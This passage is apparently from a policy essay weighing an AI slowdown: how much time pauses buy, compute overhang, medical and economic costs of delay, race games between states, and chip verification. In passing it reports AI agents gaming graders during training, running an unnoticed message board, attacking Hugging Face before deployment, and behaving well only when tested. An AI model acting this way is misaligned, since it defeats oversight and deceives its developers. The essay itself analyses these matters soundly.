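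If AI systems do much of the safety research in future, a month of delay just before dangerous systems arrive could be far more useful than a month now. Grace listed this among the reasons for going fast at present, since a developer that can slow down only for a limited time might do better to save that time for later. But people would then be judging whether AI systems can be trusted by relying on systems they don't yet trust. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way "nebulous".

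Society also has to take many of its steps in order. Legislators have to draft a law before an agency can hire inspectors, and the inspectors have to learn the job. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly. He also wants the public to have time to deliberate about how to use AI. But extra time does not guarantee that institutions will act, as the years since the 2023 open letter show.

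Estimates of how much extra time would be enough vary widely. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay on pausing, suggests that even decades might not be enough. These are all guesses, and nobody has a good way to check them.

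The time a particular slowdown would add, d, is easier to estimate. Lifland's group modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement in a model. In the model, the waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

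Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the real delay would be somewhat longer, and all these figures are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, waiting periods will not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Most of that time would have to come from the capability thresholds in his plan, which are still unspecified.

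### Do safety researchers need stronger models?

Many people who take AI risk seriously have opposed a pause because they think it would stop safety research as well. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time. They build it, watch it fail and fix it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have forced alignment researchers to test their ideas on a model that she thought developers could already align pretty well.

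As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thought this had produced very little, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading centre for the theoretical work, had itself admitted failure. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and plausible but false speculation to become orthodoxy because nobody would have the evidence to refute it.

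Amodei makes a similar argument about 2023 but reaches a different conclusion about 2026. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, so researchers would now have plenty to study if they had more time.

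This is a good answer to Belrose in 2026. But next year's models will be more informative still, so the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown forever. It seems better to ask whether researchers still have things to learn from the models they already have. They clearly do, since a company can miss its agents' message board for months.

Amodei is probably too dismissive of a pause in 2023. Its value to alignment research may well have been small, but some of the other things he wants time for, such as public deliberation, did not depend on better models. *We're not ready* listed information security among the protections that could take years to build. Companies could have started on that with GPT-4.

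Belrose also had a more basic reason for optimism, which was that developers can inspect and change every part of a neural network. They train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its score. She argued that this would tend to remove a secret plot to harm people, because such a plot doesn't improve the score. But some bad behaviour does. If a model finds a way to fool its grader during training, gradient descent will make it more likely to do so again. The agents in July were trying to do roughly the same thing. Belrose could reply that OpenAI found the problem while the damage was still small, which is how her feedback loop is supposed to work. That reply is fair as long as companies keep finding such problems while they are small.

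This objection applies much more to a halt in training than to other kinds of slowdown. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would let safety researchers study a new model immediately.

### The overhang, in numbers

Belrose's other main worry was that a pause would end in a sudden jump. Most proposals for a pause did not restrict research on computer hardware. She noted that the computing power available for a given price had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause, and if governments lifted the pause all at once, companies could use all of it immediately. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like this, because researchers could not use well-tested models from one generation to help them align the next. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also raised this build-up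 of computing power in response to Grace's essay, and added that improvements in algorithms would accumulate too.

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can catch up on the size of their training runs when it ends. Suppose that the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and give today's largest run a size of 1. Without a pause, a company can start a run of size 5 in one year and size 25 in two. Now suppose governments forbid runs larger than 1 for exactly a year, while companies go on buying chips as before. On the day the pause ends, a company can start a run of size 5, as it could have without the pause, but it will have skipped every size in between.

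Even in this case the freeze gains some time. A model that needs a run of size 2 would have been possible after about five months, and now has to wait twelve. The freeze delays a model that needs a run of size 4 by less than two months, and doesn't delay models that need a run of size 5 or more. It also doesn't make AI arrive earlier. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, and the company has no more chips at the end of the year than it would have had anyway, unless it bought more with the money it saved on training.

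The example assumes that companies buy as many chips during the freeze as they would have bought without it. They might well buy fewer, because investors pay for chips partly in the expectation of new models. If the available computing power grows by a factor of g during the freeze and fivefold a year afterwards, the lasting delay in months is

12 × (1 − ln g / ln 5).

| Growth in computing power during the freeze | Jump when the freeze ends | Lasting delay |
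|---|---|---|
| 5 times, as before | 5 times | None |
| 3 times | 3 times | About 4 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | About 7 months |
| 1.3 times (better chips for the same money, at Belrose's rate) | 1.3 times | About 10 months |
| None | None | 12 months |

In Belrose's example, a ten-year pause ends with a 16-fold jump. At fivefold growth a year, companies would make the same increase in about 21 months without a pause. If only hardware prices changed, a ten-year pause would therefore still delay later models by more than eight years. Her objection still holds in one respect, which is that nearly two years of growth would arrive at once.

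This calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms. If researchers keep improving their methods during the freeze, the jump will be larger and the lasting delay shorter. A freeze on training also wouldn't prevent companies from using their new chips to run more copies of existing models, including copies that work on AI research.

Governments could avoid the jump by lifting the freeze gradually. If they let the largest run grow fivefold a year from its old size, everything above that size would come a year late. But companies would always own about five times as many chips as they could use for training, and they would lobby hard to use the rest. Belrose expected politics to make the end of a pause rushed or haphazard. Limiting chip purchases as well would make this easier, since the jump can't exceed what companies have stored up.

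Someone who agrees with Belrose that nearly all the danger comes from sudden progress might still prefer no pause to one that gains ten months and ends in a small jump. For most other people, the overhang is a reason to design a pause carefully and to expect less benefit from it than its length suggests.

### Whom a slowdown would restrain

Extra time can make AI more dangerous if less careful developers use it. Belrose assumed that any realistic pause would cover only some Western countries. She predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would work, perhaps remotely, for laboratories in countries without a pause. She also expected illegal laboratories to rent hardware abroad and take less care than legal ones. Legal laboratories, she thought, would look for loopholes, and safety researchers might need government approval for their experiments.

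Shah feared a similar result within one country. If campaigners won public support for limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence, the limits might bind the companies that have safety teams, while companies that scoff at the idea of general intelligence would say they were only making powerful tools and carry on. He also thought he could do more good with his limited effort by working on alignment techniques than by trying to stop anyone building AI.

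His example is mainly a drafting problem. A law with thresholds for computing power and money, like Anthropic's June framework, applies whatever the company believes about AI. It also helps that there are few companies to cover. Alberto wrote in September that two American companies dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. A careless developer outside the law starts from behind, so it becomes the main danger only if it overtakes the leaders before the slowdown ends. The length of the lead is therefore a rough limit on how long a partial slowdown can safely last. It is harder to say whether the lead over China is long enough, or whether China would slow down too.

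Grace points out that people outside the AI safety community could also work on a slowdown. An alignment researcher such as Shah may be right to keep doing research while others do the lobbying.

Grace also questioned whether a careful developer has to keep up with a reckless one. She built a spreadsheet model in which the rival puts everything into capabilities, and unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. If the careful developer puts everything into safety, it gives up all chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work benefits the rival. In this model the careful developer should still put everything into safety, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the chance of winning. Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good and that the answer changes with the assumptions.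 The crucial assumption is that the rival would use the safety work, and a truly reckless rival might not. Still, anyone who objects that the reckless would get there first also has to say how much more dangerous that would be.

The objection is strongest against a voluntary pause by the most careful companies and much weaker against a law that binds every frontier company in a country with a comfortable lead.

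### Signs that the time is well used

Amodei agrees that a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities. One is operational excellence, which means fixing weaknesses in monitoring, training environments and the sandboxes meant to isolate a model from other systems. The others are alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and better testing.

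Anthropic's six-week delay is an early chance to see what a company does with extra time. The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI. The Straits Times reported that it also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures are better than nothing, but they mostly measure effort. The number of fixes would be more informative if outsiders knew how serious the issues were and how many remained. Fixing security issues can also be split among many people, so Anthropic might have done it by moving the same staff without delaying anything, although Amodei says the delay helped it move them.

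A more informative measure would be how long a company takes to notice that its agents are misbehaving. OpenAI missed the message board for months. If companies began to catch such things within days, that would be progress. It would also be useful to measure how often agents leave their authorised scope, provided that testers look equally hard each time. If the rate fell while models became more capable, safety work would be gaining on capabilities. But a powerful model may behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested, so testers would have to interpret the rate carefully.

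Companies could reduce that problem with blind trials. An outside team would train a hidden flaw into a model, and the company's researchers would have to find it without knowing what it was. If they found more of these flaws each year, their methods would be improving, which a count of published papers can't show. Before the next model is trained, researchers could also write down how they expect it to misbehave, and then check their predictions against what it does.

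All these measures work better if the company sets its goals before the delay begins and somebody else judges the results. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the judgement to Anthropic. The evaluators it is now letting in could make that judgement more independent, but METR's experience with redactions suggests that the public may not see the evidence for it.

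Good results would also be more reassuring about some dangers than others. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he doubts that careful operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a company could use every month of a delay well, with falling incident rates as evidence, and still not know whether its next model was safe to build.

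## What does delay cost?

Even if extra time would make AI safer, people might lose more by waiting than they gain. That depends on what advanced AI could do for them and on whose interests count.

The largest loss from delay is probably medical. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and restore old people to youthful health. Delay would also postpone economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told the university's Institute for Economic Policy Research that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet. Poor people might benefit most from AI, since their lives are harder and tend to be shorter.

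All this assumes that the benefits would reach ordinary people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the life-extending treatments. Even if each of them gained more than a thousand years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

A slowdown wouldn't postpone every benefit. If governments stopped companies from training stronger models, doctors and drug researchers could keep using the existing ones. Some benefits would arrive slowly even without a slowdown. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of general human ability would quickly cut death rates, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread. Treatments designed by a superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

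### If future people count fully

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the classic treatment of this question, estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. On its most conservative figures, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

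It is easy to see roughly where this figure comes from. Suppose the good future would last L years and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. Delaying it by d years loses about p × d years of it on average, and raising the probability by Δp gains Δp × L. The two are equal when

d = L × Δp / p.

With L at a billion years, Δp at 0.01 and p close to 1, a delay of up to 10 million years would be worthwhile. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one part in a billion.

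The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks it works for any moral view on which more good lives are better and lives in the distant future count about as much as lives now. It does assume that failing to create a happy person is a loss, which many philosophers deny.

Accepting the argument doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown, however. By the same reasoning, a badly designed pause that raised the risk by one part in a million would be a terrible idea. Someone who gives future people full weight can more or less ignore what is lost by delaying, but then the case for delay depends entirely on whether it makes AI safer.

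### If only people now alive count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody in particular. The simplest version counts only people who are already alive. Delay does serious harm to this group, because some of them will die before AI can help.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and a misaligned one would kill everybody. Then 0.75% of existing people would die during a one-year delay, and the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it cut the risk of killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because the people who die during the delay would have been saved only if the launch had gone well.) If an aligned superintelligence would prevent only half of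 these deaths, the required reduction in risk is half as large.

It may make more sense to count years of life than deaths. People who die during the delay lose the years that AI would have added. A catastrophe takes those years from everyone, and it also takes the rest of their normal lives, which is about 40 years on average. If AI would prevent a share s of deaths and give each person it saves G extra years, the break-even reduction in percentage points is

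0.75 × sG / (40 + sG).

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Counting deaths | Counting years, 20 extra for each person saved | Counting years, 1,360 extra for each person saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| A tenth | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The right-hand column barely falls until the share is very small. If being saved means living another 1,360 years, even a one-in-ten chance of it is worth more than the rest of an ordinary life. Someone who finds that hard to accept probably doesn't value the thousandth extra year as much as the first.

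Grace cited surveys of machine learning researchers that put the risk at 5–10%. If the risk is 10% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay in every cell of the table. If the risk is 5%, the same work lowers it by half a point, which is more than enough if AI would add 20 years to people's lives but not enough if it would add centuries. So a person who cares only about people now alive could reasonably support or oppose the delay.

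The calculation depends on how long the benefits are delayed, which may be much less than the length of the slowdown. To be justified, Anthropic's six-week postponement would have to reduce the risk by almost 0.09 points if it delayed superintelligence by the full six weeks, but by only about 0.005 points if it delayed the benefits by two or three days, as in Lifland's model.

### Bostrom's case for haste

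In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works through the person-affecting view in detail. He thinks superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which some people compare it.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

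(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. More generally, the limit is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m is the yearly chance of dying and q is the quality of life, before AI (0) and after it (1).

The 97% figure is striking but not very useful, because nobody has to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r, and the launch time that maximises life expectancy is

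t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and over nine years for 50%. Launching immediately can also be best when safety work progresses very slowly. If an initial risk of 50% falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

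These waits are probably much too short, because Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That gets the average right but puts too many deaths early. The actual death rate for the coming year is 0.75%. If m₀ is 0.75%, the eight-month wait becomes more than eleven years. That is too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but even at 1% a year the wait would be between eight and nine years. Most people would call that a long pause, and Bostrom's formula produces it without giving any weight to future generations.

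Bostrom calculates that the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before, and disappears if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. This assumes that a company can safely contain a finished superintelligence during the pause, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before they were deployed.

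Many of Bostrom's readers objected more to his moral starting point than to his numbers. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and the eight months became 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. He also warned readers not to fixate on the numbers and acknowledged that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

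Readers may forget these qualifications. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has more to gain from haste than most people.

### Growth against survival

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much existential risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his model, a planner decides how long to use an AI technology that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

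A simplified version shows how the choice works. Suppose AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and causes extinction at a rate δ. After T years, humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT), and consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). The planner then switches the AI off, and people live at that level from then on. To maximise e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the wellbeing that people get from consuming c, the planner should stop when

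u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each new luxury adds less to their lives. Eventually, more growth isn't worth risking everything.

Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity has a 33% chance of dying out. If extra consumption loses its value faster (u = 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set at 1), the planner stops after about four and a half years, at a total risk of just over 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on under either assumption about wellbeing.

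Bostrom summarises Jones as finding that the best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists disagree about that, so the model can't determine how much risk to take. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces death rates. Extra years of healthy life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption, so the case for haste depends much more on medicine than on growth. But extra income helps a poor family a great deal, and my simplified planner would hide that by using a single average income.

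*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause and growth without AI. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on the best length for a pause. With the code corrected, some pauses were worthwhile after all. The error is a reason for caution about basing policy on any one of these models.

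### A pause that never ends

All these calculations assume that the delay ends. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that it might not, and that effective altruists would make an indefinite pause more likely by campaigning for a generic one. He pointed out that some moratoriums end quickly, as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974 did, while others become permanent bans. He thought an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one and probably worse than no pause.

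Nuclear power is a worrying precedent. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) wrote that regulation usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones, and that American regulators had blocked new nuclear plants from 1975 until 2023. That is an exaggeration, since utilities finished dozens of previously ordered reactors in those years, but new orders nearly stopped. Bostrom describes how something similar could happen with AI even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge would prefer to wait a little longer, and by the time they were old enough to be in a hurry, younger people would have replaced them.

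A pause that became permanent could be very bad for people now alive. If Bostrom is right about the 1,400 years, never getting superintelligence is almost as bad for them as dying in a catastrophe. A pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent would then have to reduce the risk from AI by nearly a percentage point to make up for that chance. A truly permanent ban would also be an existential catastrophe for future people, but laws are rarely permanent, and a ban that lasted two centuries would do future people very little harm.

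The best reply to Barnett is to propose a pause that is hard to extend by accident. Legislators can set an end date, so that continuing the pause takes a new vote. Bostrom notes that a pause by a leading company ends automatically when its rivals catch up. The risk of accidental extension is greatest under a worldwide ban, where exit conditions matter most. It also seems fair to weigh this fear against the fact that campaigners have struggled since 2023 to get any general pause at all.

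### Other dangers in the meantime

While humanity waits, it could also suffer some other catastrophe that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed this continuing background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of background risk lowers it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

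The result depends heavily on the background risk. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and that chance falls by a tenth with each year of waiting. If everything else has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, it is best to wait about 22 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best wait is less than a year and a half.

A yearly extinction risk as high as 1% seems hard to defend. One of Bostrom's readers guessed that nuclear war and similar disasters might have a yearly probability of that size, but expected them to set civilisation back by centuries, not end it. Such a setback would still be dreadful for people now alive, so the objection has more force on a person-affecting view. AI also creates some of the background risk. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons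 or set off a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep a late pause short, but it is equally a reason to slow down before such systems exist, since that would postpone the dangers.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Nobody has asked the eight billion people who might die in an AI catastrophe whether they want to take the chance. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this problem clearer, because patients normally decide whether to have an operation. In the discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and puts a utilitarian planner in charge of the timing. People may want the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand, whatever that does to their life expectancy. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who makes it. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't give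 a company the right to decide.

Supporters of speed can reply that people who are dying now never consented to wait. The strength of this comparison depends on whether blocking a cure harms patients or merely fails to help them. One of Bostrom's readers compared a government that delays medical progress to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another answered that the disease causes the harm, and that patients have no claim on discoveries not yet made. The second view seems closer to how people usually think, since most of us would judge a company that killed a million people more harshly than a regulator that delayed a drug that would have saved as many. But the delay still matters a great deal, as it did with the strep A vaccines.

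Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out both launching and waiting, so the practical question is who may decide for others. An elected government has a better claim than a company that profits from going ahead, although it can't speak for people in other countries. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that American voters would choose caution, though they might choose differently if they came to believe that AI could cure their parents.

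## Can rivals slow down together?

Many people who want a slowdown doubt it can happen, because each company and country expects the others to carry on. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July 2026 letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Gao concluded that everyone must slow down together. Donald Trump drew the opposite conclusion. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way.

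Trump is right to refuse if racing is the best choice whatever China does. Whether it is depends on how dangerous the race is, as a small example shows.

### A race between two countries

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, so they need only trust each other. Trust isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who trusts the other still gains by betraying them.

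Suppose two equally strong countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins alone gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both pause, each gets 60. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 50. A catastrophe gives both of them −300, whoever caused it. These numbers are invented. If the risk of catastrophe is p when one country races and r when both do, the average payoffs are

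- 100 − 400p for racing while the other pauses,
- −300p for pausing while the other races,
- 50 − 350r for each country if both race.

| Risk if one races / if both race | Race alone | Pause while the other races | Both race | Both pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 80 | −15 | 22 | 60 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 12% / 20% | 52 | −36 | −20 | 60 | Do the same as the other |
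| 12% / 30% | 52 | −36 | −55 | 60 | Pause, whatever the other does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 22 each, when they could have had 60. The second row is a stag hunt, and a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. In the third row, a country should pause even if it is sure its rival will race, because a second racer adds so much danger.

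The governments here act on their beliefs about the risk, so two that put it at 5% and 8% will race even if the real figures are 12% and 30%.

Fear of losing and desire to win also have different effects. If defeat by a rival is much worse than in the table, say −100 instead of 0, a country will pause alone only if it thinks a two-sided race carries a risk of at least about 50%, up from about 25%. But it would still rather pause than race if it knew its rival was pausing. A bigger prize is a greater obstacle to a joint pause because it makes racing against a paused rival more attractive. If winning alone is worth 200, a country will prefer to race against a paused rival until the risk passes 28%, compared with 10% in the table. Reassurance that the other side is pausing can help a government that races out of fear, but a government that wants the prize also has to expect that cheating will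 fail.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more general model. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and one may be ahead. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but makes it less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage, and W = 1 means winner takes all. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

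Let q be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ s × W × q × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

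For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races can no longer be very confident of winning.

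In this model, a state that is well ahead has less reason to race than the state behind it. Once C reaches about 1, a leader with a 90% chance of winning an even contest should pause whatever its rival does. The follower should keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.7, since it has little chance of winning otherwise.

Pausing probably looks better in the model than it would in practice, because in the model it removes all the risk and one of the states still gets superintelligence safely in the end. A real pause could fail because of a secret project, and it would delay the benefits. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. A government can set up a safety institute and still care more about winning. Two of the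 seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The paper does refute the claim that racing must be in a state's interest, but it remains uncertain whether the United States or China is near the threshold.

### What inspectors would check

Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, can make a pause possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first row of the table, a country that secretly races gets 80 instead of 60. Suppose that inspectors might discover this early enough for the other country to restart on equal terms, which would leave the cheater with 22. If the chance of discovery is c, cheating doesn't pay when

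80 × (1 − c) + 22c < 60,

or when c is above about 34%. Inspectors could miss most violations and still deter a government that cares only about its average payoff. A country that regards a successful breakout as the end of its independence will want much better odds.

Computing hardware is the easiest thing to inspect. The participants in the 2023 debate that Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* disagreed about whether a pause could work, but they broadly agreed that governments would enforce one by monitoring high-performance chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors then have to account for everything above it.

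Each country would first declare its chips and their locations. Other countries could compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records, electricity use, satellite pictures and tips from whistleblowers. The statistician William Fithian pointed out to Nautilus that American businesses also report such expensive equipment to the tax authorities, because they lose large deductions if they don't. A few missing chips wouldn't matter much at first. If GPT-6 Astra needed 100,000 chips for four to six months, a hidden stock of 5,000 similar chips would take roughly seven to ten years to do the same work.

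Next, inspectors visit the data centres. They count the chips and check that nobody has moved them or connected them in a forbidden way. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, while chips that use a finished model to answer users' questions (inference) can work with slower connections. Article VII of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips.

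The third step is to audit training runs. A developer declares how much computing power a permitted run will use and which methods, and inspectors compare this with the records from the chips. They also have to make sure that chips supposedly serving customers aren't secretly training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three ways to do that:

- The operator proves that declared work takes up more than 95% of the chips' computation, or accounts for their memory in a similar way.
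- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run.
- Inspectors recompute a sample of the answers on trusted hardware, so that almost no hidden data can leave the chips among them.

The essay's author would accept any one of these but knew of no prototype that met the required standard. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores another method, checking declared work against measurements of the electric current an Nvidia chip draws. Such methods are promising, but countries would want to see them withstand determined attempts to cheat before relying on them for security.

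A crude alternative is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify, as Article VII would require. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the chips have no power. This test is simple, but the country would lose everything those chips contributed to its economy. Immature verification technology therefore makes a pause more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

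Inspectors have more trouble with progress that doesn't need a big training run. As *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Better training data also improves models, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such improvements could be hard for inspectors to detect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* goes further and treats the impossibility of verifying frontier capability as the decisive objection to a pause. That objection would be decisive against a limit defined by capability alone. A limit on chips is easier to check, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve.

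### A draft treaty with a research ban

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

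The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many operations in training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

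The limits are consistent at first. If each H100 does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years of such improvement, the same 16 chips could match the capability of the original four-year run in under three weeks.

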